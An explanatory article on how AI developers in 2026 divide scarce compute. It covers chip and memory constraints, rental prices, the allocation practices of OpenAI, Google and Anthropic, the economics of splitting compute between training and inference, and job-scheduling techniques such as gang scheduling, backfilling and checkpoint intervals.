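# How AI developers allocate scarce high-capability compute among workloads and model instances

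## What high-capability compute is and why it is scarce

Compute is the computing capacity that AI developers use to build and run their models. The term covers chips and, in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, the networking and storage around them. Developers measure compute in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money. For most of 2026, the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wanted more compute than they could get. A chip that is answering a customer's question cannot test a researcher's idea at the same time, so a person or a piece of software has to decide which work the chip does.

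### Chips, memory and links

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it takes a huge number of multiplications and additions with them. An accelerator is a chip designed for that kind of arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, is the industry's standard point of comparison. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and the B200, B300 and GB300 belong to the newer, faster Blackwell generation.

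A high-capability chip needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, because it must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory beside the processor. Google's seventh-generation TPU has 192 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 7.37 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Reading all of it once therefore takes about 26 milliseconds. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and must read the weights it uses for every token, so a chip serving a single user spends most of its time reading memory. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights.

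Large models also need more memory than a single chip has. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. That takes six of those TPUs, which must exchange intermediate results for every token, so the links between chips can matter as much as the chips. Google connects up to 9,216 of these TPUs in one "pod". More generally, a cluster is a group of machines that share a network and, usually, a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs where and when.

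Training sets a model's weights. Each chip calculates corrections to the weights from its share of the data, and the chips combine their corrections before any of them starts the next step, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole job. One such job can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs and tests that researchers use to decide what to include in the big run. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. One user's request rarely depends on another's, so a developer can spread inference over many separate groups of chips, even in different cities, but the demand never stops and it rises with every new customer.

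### What makes capacity high-capability

Compute can be "high-capability" because the chips are fast and have a lot of memory, because many chips are tightly connected in one block, or because the environment is secured and monitored. A task may need only one of these.

For example, a firm that serves a trillion-weight model anyone can download wants chips with large, fast memory. With half the memory per chip, each copy of the model would need eleven chips instead of six, and more data would have to move among them. But each copy runs independently, so the firm doesn't need thousands of chips linked together. It also has no secret weights to protect.

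SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, lacked a connected block of chips at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. It tried to join the site with two others more than ten miles away and train Grok, xAI's model, on all three. According to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, signals took too long to travel between the sites, and Colossus 1 mixed Hopper, Blackwell and older chips, so the fast ones had to wait for the slow ones. In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that Anthropic wanted it for inference, to relieve the usage limits on its Claude models. The chips were good enough to serve customers but badly arranged for a training run, and a uniform block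 of older chips might well have trained Grok better.

Workloads that need very little hardware can still need a secured environment. One old server may be enough to test whether a small unreleased model can break into computer networks, but the test also needs a barrier between the model and the internet, protection for the weights, and a record of everything the model does. Security can also be a condition of ordinary rental deals. When Musk appealed in December 2026 for GB300 systems to rent for Grok inference, the systems had to be online already and have "good software and physical security", according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

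### Prices and shortage in 2026

Rental prices are the best public sign of scarcity, though they cover only rented compute. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity rented without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU. The Wall Street Journal, using SemiAnalysis data, reported that by October 2026 the one-year contract price had risen 60% in a year (the story also ran in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*).

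Other measures also show rental prices rising, but by different amounts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 between January and October 2026. Those figures come from the price tracker Ornn by way of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January, although chips that old usually lose value. Price estimates also depend on whether they use transactions or advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The transaction price is close to the Journal's figure, since $1.70 plus 60% is $2.72.

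Contract terms became stricter as prices rose. Cloud companies moved to multiyear contracts with up to 30% due upfront, according to the Hindustan Times story. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026) found that by mid-2026 only a few "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs to rent them out, still offered one-year terms, and some of those wanted full payment in advance.

AI developers and their suppliers also report a shortage. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing for lack of compute, according to the Wall Street Journal's *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, carried by Hindustan Times in April. Traffic through OpenAI's interface for software developers had risen from six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. In August, Mint's *Did Microsoft and Amazon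 earnings reinforce AI as the next growth engine?* reported that Microsoft blamed a lack of GPUs for holding back its cloud business, and that Amazon warned AI demand could exceed its cloud capacity through 2028. These companies have a reason to talk up demand, since they are asking investors to pay for more data centers, so their statements are weaker evidence of scarcity than rental prices are.

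Supply did not catch up because, according to SemiAnalysis, the bottleneck shifted from data centers in 2025 to chip production by early 2026 and financing by the middle of that year. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) also reported late deliveries. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and leases in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside suppliers delivered some of their capacity late.

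In November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays the details, an executive at an inference company said multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI developers. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said startups had committed to more capacity than they could use. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* adds that one of them was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its core AI business.

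The shortage probably caused part of this surplus. The Hindustan Times story had already reported that some companies were signing for more capacity than they needed, to be safe, and that startups were reselling capacity after the demand they predicted failed to appear. When contracts run for years and on-demand capacity has sold out, ordering extra is a sensible precaution, and the spare chips reach the market later.

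The weakness also seems to be uneven. IBTimes UK reported that SemiAnalysis measured a 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices in November. Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising significantly for large blocks with good networking. Musk's company rents out large blocks, so his claim needs outside support, and there is a little. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut the rents it charges for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%. Anthropic was reportedly giving up a cluster of about 50,000 older H200s, while it had committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for compute through 2029, so it appears to be changing the kind of compute it holds. None of the published price series separates large connected blocks from small ones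 well enough to test Musk's claim.

### Who uses the world's compute

The research group Epoch AI has made the most careful public estimates of how much compute the leading laboratories use. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic and dividing by the H100's rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory, links between chips or security, so a million H100-equivalents spread across small sites count the same as a million in one cluster.

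Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, with the warning that they are more tentative than the group's usual work:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | its disclosed data center power, 1.9 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo putting Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts; one large Amazon site |
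| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | its Colossus sites, plus smaller ones |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million or so | Google's statement that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | outside estimates of Meta's split in mid-2025 |

The world total is uncertain as well. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's estimated share is 10–15%, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share is 15–20%, and the share of all five developers is under half. The rest is used for tasks such as recommending posts and advertisements, or for running smaller companies' models.

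The leading AI laboratories are short of compute, even though most of the world's supply goes to other uses. They can bid for more, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight market in early 2026. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If two developers that together had 20% of the world's compute kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world's total kept growing threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

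### What a chip-hour costs

Besides the rent, using a chip for an hour has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of that hour. At the October transaction price, renting 1,000 H100s for a week comes to about $460,000, so an owner who uses them gives up at least that much in rent. The loss may be far greater if the chips could instead have helped a training run finish a week sooner. According to the Hindustan Times story, OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly because coding and business products could make better use of the chips.

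Chips can be scarce even while much of their capacity sits idle. Occupancy is the fraction of available chip time that the scheduler has assigned to jobs, and utilization is the fraction of a chip's capacity that its job uses. A cluster with 95% occupancy and 40% utilization uses 38% of its theoretical capacity for useful arithmetic. Bug.hr cites utilization of 40% at rival laboratories and about 11% at Colossus, which at 95% occupancy would use about 10% of its theoretical capacity. Utilization may be even lower at ordinary companies. Cast AI measured an average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of business clusters, according to TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused*, though the company sells software for cutting cloud costs and so benefits from reports of waste.

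Preemption means stopping a running job so that another can use its chips. A training job that regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state, loses only the work done since the last save. Cloud companies sell interruptible "spot" capacity, which in November 2026 cost about 46% less than uninterrupted capacity for recent GPUs and about 60% less for old ones, according to AIMultiple's *GPU index* (2026). For recent GPUs, avoiding interruption therefore costs nearly as much as the spot capacity itself. These discounts do not account for the cost of restarting interrupted work.

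Developers allocate compute at several levels. Executives set a budget that divides the company's capacity among teams. Within each team's share, jobs wait in a queue and a scheduler picks which runs next. A person or the scheduler must also match each job to a faster or slower chip. Once a model is in service, software decides which copy of the model handles each request and how long the request waits. Some work also needs the developer's permission first, because it runs in a secured environment that only certain people and models may use, even when chips there are free.

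## How a company divides its chips among research, training and customers

Before a scheduler places any job, an AI company has to decide how much compute will serve customers and how much will go to research and development, which includes experiments and the training of new models. Serving customers brings in money now, while research may bring in much more in a year or two, or nothing.

### The value of the last unit

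In economics, a limited resource produces the most total value when the last unit is worth the same in every use. Suppose the last 1,000 chips serving customers earn a company $2 million a week, and another 1,000 chips in research would be worth $3 million a week. The company should move some chips to research. It gives up its least profitable requests first, so each further move costs more. Each move also adds less value to research, because the best ideas already have chips. When both figures reach, say, $2.5 million, moving more chips no longer helps.

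Let R be the compute for research, with value f(R), and C the compute for customers, with value g(C). If R + C is fixed, the best split has f′(R) = g′(C), where f′ and g′ are the value added by one more unit of compute.

An extra chip should go to the use where it adds the most value, even if another use has a higher average value per chip. Serving customers may earn far more per chip than research does and still not justify extra chips, because the customers still waiting would pay little. This rule assumes that compute can be divided into small pieces with falling returns, which isn't true of a large training run. The run may gain almost nothing from half the chips it needs, so the company has to compare the value of giving it the whole block with the value of everything else the block could do.

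The value of research is harder to estimate. The people who know a project best are usually the ones who want chips for it, so they tend to overestimate its value. Companies have tried different ways to deal with this.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

In a 2025 interview, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described how the company divides its chips. Top executives set the split between research and products. Research leaders then divide the research share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips from one group to another.

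Under this arrangement, researchers compete for chips mainly with other researchers. A project leader doesn't have to show each week that an experiment is worth more than another thousand ChatGPT subscribers, because executives have already decided how to split chips between research and products. The drawback is that the split can become outdated before they review it. If a product suddenly becomes popular, one more chip may be worth far more serving its users than doing research.

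*OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* (August 2026) reported that Brockman had since taken control of all four arms of the company, including the consumer business, the enterprise business and the coding product Codex, as other executives left. He can now settle many disputes between products that used to require agreement among several people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was focusing on the company's direction and its plans to sell shares.

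Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, which summarizes a 2026 interview with Brockman, reports that OpenAI's executives settled on only two top priorities, a personal assistant and a work agent that can solve difficult problems for its users. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to support both at once. It had already moved the compute for its video product Sora to another line of models, although Machine Heart, unlike the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora had not shut down.

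### Google's market and what replaced it

Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, once gave each researcher credits to bid for chips in an internal system where prices rose and fell with demand. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. Researchers could pool credits with colleagues to run something larger than their own credits allowed. Goldie said people also used their teammates' credits while the teammates slept or were on vacation.

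DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, had a more top-down structure. Google merged the two into Google DeepMind in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had pushed it to invest in large language models, and the new laboratory concentrated on one family of models, Gemini. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, according to Dai, but the pool shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some of the researchers abandoned their work.

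Dai said that researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those easier to justify. In 2025, Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on this kind of visual reasoning, concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found a startup. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers join the big language model projects partly because they won't get any accelerators otherwise.

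Even prominent researchers can lose compute to other projects. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. The same story reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated that long-term research got too little compute.

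Google told Bloomberg it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company's leaders first make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models, because everything else Google does depends on them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that paying customers come first, but it doesn't address Dai's complaint about how Google DeepMind divides its compute internally, because a laboratory can have plenty of chips and still put nearly all of them into Gemini.

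Most of the researchers in the Bloomberg story now run startups that compete with Google for staff and investors, so they are not neutral. They left at different times from 2023 on and may not know the current process. But they agree on the main points, and the Journal's separate reporting about Hassabis, who had a strong reason to defend the laboratory he was running, supports their account.

### Markets and hierarchies compared

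The credit system at Brain dealt with inflated estimates by making researchers bid for chips. Bidding too much left a researcher with fewer credits for the next experiment, whereas exaggerating in a meeting has no such penalty. Prices also encourage researchers to delay work that isn't urgent. If chips cost twice as much on Monday as on Saturday, they will run that work on Saturday without a manager having to identify it. The last chip goes to whoever will give up the most for it, which brings the allocation among researchers close to the equal-value rule.

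But the bids measure value to researchers, who may care more about a clever paper than about the company's next product. They also depend on who received the credits. And a market of many small budgets is bad at assembling a large block of chips. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for three months, and 500 researchers each have enough credits for 20 chips for that long. The run can start only if all 500 contribute, so any one of them can block it, even if nearly everyone would benefit from the finished model.

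A hierarchy can assemble that block with one decision, which is probably why Google moved toward one when its models became so large. Leaders can also consider things that no single researcher's bid would include, such as a contract with a big customer or a rival's release. However, they have to judge hundreds of projects they don't know well, so they favor the ones that are easy to explain. Researchers respond by choosing such projects or by lobbying. Goldie said that requests for compute at Google could need permission from about ten layers of management. Promises are also weaker under a hierarchy, since the person who grants compute can take it back. Dai said startups have an advantage here because a company that has paid for a year of compute knows it will get it.

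Top-down control doesn't always leave speculative work short of compute. Ioannis Antonoglou, a former DeepMind researcher, said he had ample compute for AlphaGo, a long shot that management backed and that went on to beat one of the world's best Go players. Later, when he worked on Gemini, he thought Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. At Google, the merger, the rise of large models and the chip shortage all came within a few years, so complaints about the new system may partly be about scarcity, and a steep rise in chip prices would have made researchers unhappy under a market too.

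Leaders could combine the two by reserving a block of chips for the main training run and letting researchers bid for the rest. Some laboratories allocate the remainder by other rules, such as the time budgets at the nonprofit institute Ai2.

### Anthropic's shared pool

According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders who want more chips for customers and fewer for research can't outvote the founders.

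Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the prospectus to work out where the money went in the first half of 2026:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users' share, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
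| Research, training and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Revenue, for comparison | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

Paying customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill, a smaller share than a year earlier. But these accounting categories don't exactly match how the chips are used. When Anthropic's engineers write code with Claude, the company counts the cost under research and development, although the chips do the same work as they would for a customer. The figures for free access and research are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

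Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it decides the split. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. This is the equal-value rule, but it leaves out how Anthropic measures the productivity of an experiment, which is the difficult part.

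Anthropic reported that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and on average it earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them. It still put two thirds of its compute into research and internal use. If an extra dollar of serving would have brought in close to the average, Anthropic must believe that its last dollar of research is worth several dollars. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the unmet demand came from fixed-fee subscribers who had reached their usage limits, and serving them more wouldn't have raised revenue right away.

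A shared pool also lets the split change during the day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025, most of the million Trainium 2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier, a group of data centers in three states, were doing inference for Anthropic. In the evening, when fewer people were using Claude, Anthropic ran training on some of the chips and paused those runs during the day. At night an extra chip adds little to customer service, so it is better used for training, even if the run must stop every morning.

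When its pool of compute was too small, Anthropic bought more at a high price. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and nearly $10 billion in the third (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). About half of the third quarter's compute spending, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to an amended prospectus from November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This short-term spending, together with $2.0 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

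Anthropic paid the premium, which suggests that it valued its last unit of compute at more than the ordinary price. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.08 to about $1.70. This doesn't necessarily mean that it used its chips less well, because any of the extra compute that trained models for sale in 2027 will bring in revenue only then.

### What the research share buys

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) found that between a tenth and a quarter of AI companies' R&D compute spending went to the training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), and models that the companies never released.

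| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax published their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of each final training run, Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations in the run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rent. They assumed that the chips reached 15–35% of their peak speed in the main stage of training and rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For a run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, the middle of those ranges gives about $2.5 million and the extremes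 give $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The shares in the table are therefore rough.

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12%, like the others. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

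The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

A training run can use a small share of a year's compute but a large share of the chips while it runs. A run that takes half of a laboratory's research chips for ten weeks uses only about 10% of the year's research chip time, but it leaves everyone else with half the usual capacity for those ten weeks. This is how Google could pause research projects for a quarter even if final runs used a small part of its annual compute budget. Executives therefore have to decide when a large run happens as well as how much compute it gets. The research share must also cover safety work, for which some developers reserve capacity.

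### The balance between training and inference

Training and serving are partly substitutes, so a company has to decide how much compute to give each. It can train a small model for longer on more data, which improves the model without increasing the compute needed to run it. Or it can train less and use more compute on each request, for example by having the model write out its reasoning or by generating many answers and choosing the best one.

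Suppose the quality that users see is T^a · I^b, where T is spending on training, I is spending on inference, and a and b are positive numbers that measure how much each one helps. Raising T by 1% improves quality by about a% and costs T/100. Raising I by 1% improves it by about b% and costs I/100. The improvement for each extra dollar is therefore proportional to a/T for training and to b/I for inference. By the equal-value rule, the cheapest mix has

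a/T = b/I, and so T/I = a/b.

If training helps twice as much as inference in this sense, the company should spend twice as much on training, whatever the total budget.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same result by considering how training compute can be traded for inference compute. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a company divide inference compute by 10^α at the same quality, the best ratio of training to inference compute is α/β. In the paper's example, β = 1 and α = 2, so ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed to a hundredth. This corresponds to a = 2 and b = 1. The company in the example has 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations) and starts with 150 each for training and inference.

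If the company moves from an even split by raising training 26%, to 189, and cutting inference 37%, to 95, quality stays the same, since 1.26² × 0.63 is about 1. The total falls to about 283, so the even split wasted 17 zettaFLOP. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to 315, and the reverse step raises it to 317. At that point no trade that keeps quality the same can lower the total, because 200/100 matches the ratio a/b = 2. Dividing all 300 zettaFLOP this way gives 19% higher quality than the even split.

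A slightly wrong split between training and inference wastes little compute, but an extreme one can waste most of it. The even split wasted less than 6% of the budget even though the right ratio was two to one. In another of Epoch AI's examples, training and inference help equally, and a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP on training and 100 on inference could get the same quality with 10 on each, about a fifth of the total. Executives therefore don't need to know a and b precisely, as long as they avoid extreme splits.

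The real ratio depends on the technique. Epoch AI relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far companies could trade one kind of compute for the other. When companies train smaller models for longer, about 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training replace 0.7 of inference, which implies a best ratio of about 0.6. When models generate repeated answers that are easy to check, as in mathematics with a proof checker, 3 orders of magnitude of training replace 6 of inference, which implies a ratio of 2. If the answers are hard to check, the ratio is about 1.5. Since all of these are close to 1, Epoch AI concluded that companies should spend similar amounts on training and inference. Spending on the two would differ by more than tenfold only if the ratio were below 0.1 or above 10.

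Anthropic's spending appears to fit the theory, but it is a weak test because the theory predicts only that training and inference costs will be within a factor of ten of each other. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about twice as much on training, research and internal use as on serving paying and free users, and a year earlier the two were about equal. The first category is larger than T, the cost of training the model that customers use, because most research spending goes to experiments. If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research spending as those of the companies that Denain and Wu studied, they would have cost $0.6 to $1.3 billion, which is a fifth to a little under half of the roughly $3 billion spent on serving.

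Whether experiments should count as training is more than a bookkeeping question, because an experiment that finds a better training method improves every later model. Its value is spread over years, while the formula covers only one model and one period. Training methods have also blurred the line between training a model and running it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so much of the compute counted as training goes to running the model.

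### Why real budgets depart from the balance

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that a company knows in advance how much people will use its models, but developers have to order chips long before they find out. Their forecasts are unlikely to be right when revenue changes as much as Anthropic's has. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twenty times its quarterly average in the first half of 2025, when it would have been ordering chips for that quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

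Compute contracts prolong the effects of errors in forecasting demand. By November Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year of September 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud agreements and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Once a company owes the money, using an idle chip costs it nothing extra, so if customer demand is lower than expected, even a weak experiment is better than leaving the chip idle. If demand is higher, the company has to take chips from research, turn customers away or pay short-term prices. The share of compute that goes to research in any quarter therefore depends partly on forecasts made a year or more earlier. Some contracts are more flexible. Either side can end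 Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

Smaller companies run the same risk with less money. Noah Shinn, chief executive of the AI assistant startup Instinct, has publicly wondered whether to buy compute now for a future with 100 million users, according to Hindustan Times. An investor quoted in the story said buying too much could bankrupt a startup, while buying too little could leave it with slow growth and unhappy users.

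The value of giving research a little more compute is also hard to estimate, because most experiments lead nowhere and a few change how the company trains all its models. An executive who compares next month's revenue with the average result of past experiments may overlook the rare large success, while researchers who promise one are usually wrong. Google's old credits and OpenAI's chain of decisions change who makes the estimate without removing the uncertainty.

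Revenue is easier to count, which pushes budgets toward customers. Google's cloud business had over $460 billion in contracted work still to deliver, according to the Los Angeles Times story, and some of its customers, such as Anthropic, build models that compete with Gemini. These customers can complain or leave if Google doesn't deliver, but canceling an experiment harms nobody outside the company. Performance measures can add to this pressure. Anthropic has told investors that it wants to keep improving its revenue per dollar of compute, according to Forlini. A manager could raise that number quickly by cutting experiments, which cost money now and earn it later, even if the cuts made future models worse.

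Finally, the formula treats all units of compute as interchangeable, but chips differ. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it spent years building software that assigns workloads to them. Even so, a program written for one type may run badly on another, and a site such as Colossus 1 may be adequate for serving customers but poorly suited to a large training run. When chips can't be moved between workloads, the last unit of compute can be worth much more in research than in serving, and the company can correct the difference only with its next order.

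## How a scheduler decides whose job runs next

After a company divides its chips among teams, each team usually still has more jobs than its share can run. The scheduler picks the next job by rules that administrators have set. Researchers soon learn these rules and change what they submit, so a rule that seems sensible can work badly in practice.

### One job from submission to completion

Suppose a researcher submits a training job that needs 64 GPUs for ten hours. The scheduler first compares the job with the team's quota, the number of GPUs the team can count on. If the job fits, it goes into the queue. If not, the scheduler may reject it, hold it until the team's other jobs finish, or let it borrow another team's idle GPUs.

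Runway, a developer of video models, lets its teams borrow GPUs from one another. Some teams train models for weeks at a time, while others serve customers or run short experiments on the same clusters. According to Kafonek and Dorsey's *No Idle GPUs* (2026), each team has a reserved quota, a shared queue lends out whatever is idle, and the scheduler stops the borrowers' jobs when the owners need their chips back. Runway's GPU utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points.

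The 64 GPUs must also start together, since 63 of them are useless without the last one. But Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, places the pieces of a job one at a time by default. Lambda's *Why your Kubernetes scheduler can't handle AI workloads* gives the example of a 16-GPU job that arrives when four GPUs are free. Kubernetes may assign those four to the job, which still can't start, and no other job can use them while it waits. Two partly placed jobs can block each other forever. Gang scheduling prevents this by starting either all the pieces of a job at once or none of them.

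But gang scheduling makes large jobs hard to start, because 64 chips rarely become free at once. The scheduler can hold chips idle as other jobs finish until it has all 64. If they become free at an even rate over eight hours, each waits four hours on average, and the cluster loses 256 chip-hours to start a job that needs 640.

Backfilling recovers part of that loss by running small jobs in the gap. If 40 chips are free now and the other 24 should be free in three hours, the scheduler can run a two-hour job on 30 of the free chips without delaying the large one. A five-hour job on the same chips would have to wait. Backfilling therefore depends on estimates of how long jobs will take, and researchers tend to overestimate because many schedulers kill a job that exceeds its time limit. An inflated estimate keeps a job out of gaps it would have fit.

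Software can sometimes estimate running times better than users can. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a university cluster where 78% of users repeatedly submitted similar jobs, and trained a model on such histories. On a public record of 23,859 jobs, the model's predictions of running time were off by 32% on average, compared with 69% for Lucid, an earlier scheduler. That error is still substantial, but rarely enough to make a ten-minute job look like a ten-hour one.

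The scheduler may preempt the running 64-GPU job if a more important one arrives. The preempted job then returns to the queue, waits for another 64 chips and resumes from its last checkpoint. When it finishes, the scheduler releases the chips and adds the hours to the team's record, which may affect where the team's next job stands in the queue.

### What an interruption costs

Besides the work since its last checkpoint, a preempted job loses the time it takes to load again. Researchers can lose less work by saving more often, but saving takes time too. Let c be the time to save a checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints and M the average time between interruptions. On average an interruption comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the fraction of time lost is about

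c/τ + τ/(2M),

which is smallest when τ = √(2cM). If saving takes a minute and the scheduler interrupts the job once a day, the researcher should save about every 54 minutes, and the job loses 3.7% of its time. With an interruption every four hours, the best interval falls to 22 minutes and the loss rises to 9%. A ten-minute reload after each interruption brings the totals to 4.4% and 13%. The chips in a job all lose this time together, so one interruption of a 1,000-GPU job wastes as much as similar interruptions of a thousand single-GPU jobs.

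Badly timed preemption delays jobs much more. In *Making Sense of Job Preemption for Distributed Deep Learning Acceleration*, Go, Shin and colleagues found in records from working clusters that schedulers sometimes stop a job just after it has loaded and before it has done any work. These "futile" preemptions made jobs take about 1.6 times as long to complete, even though preemption is supposed to shorten waits.

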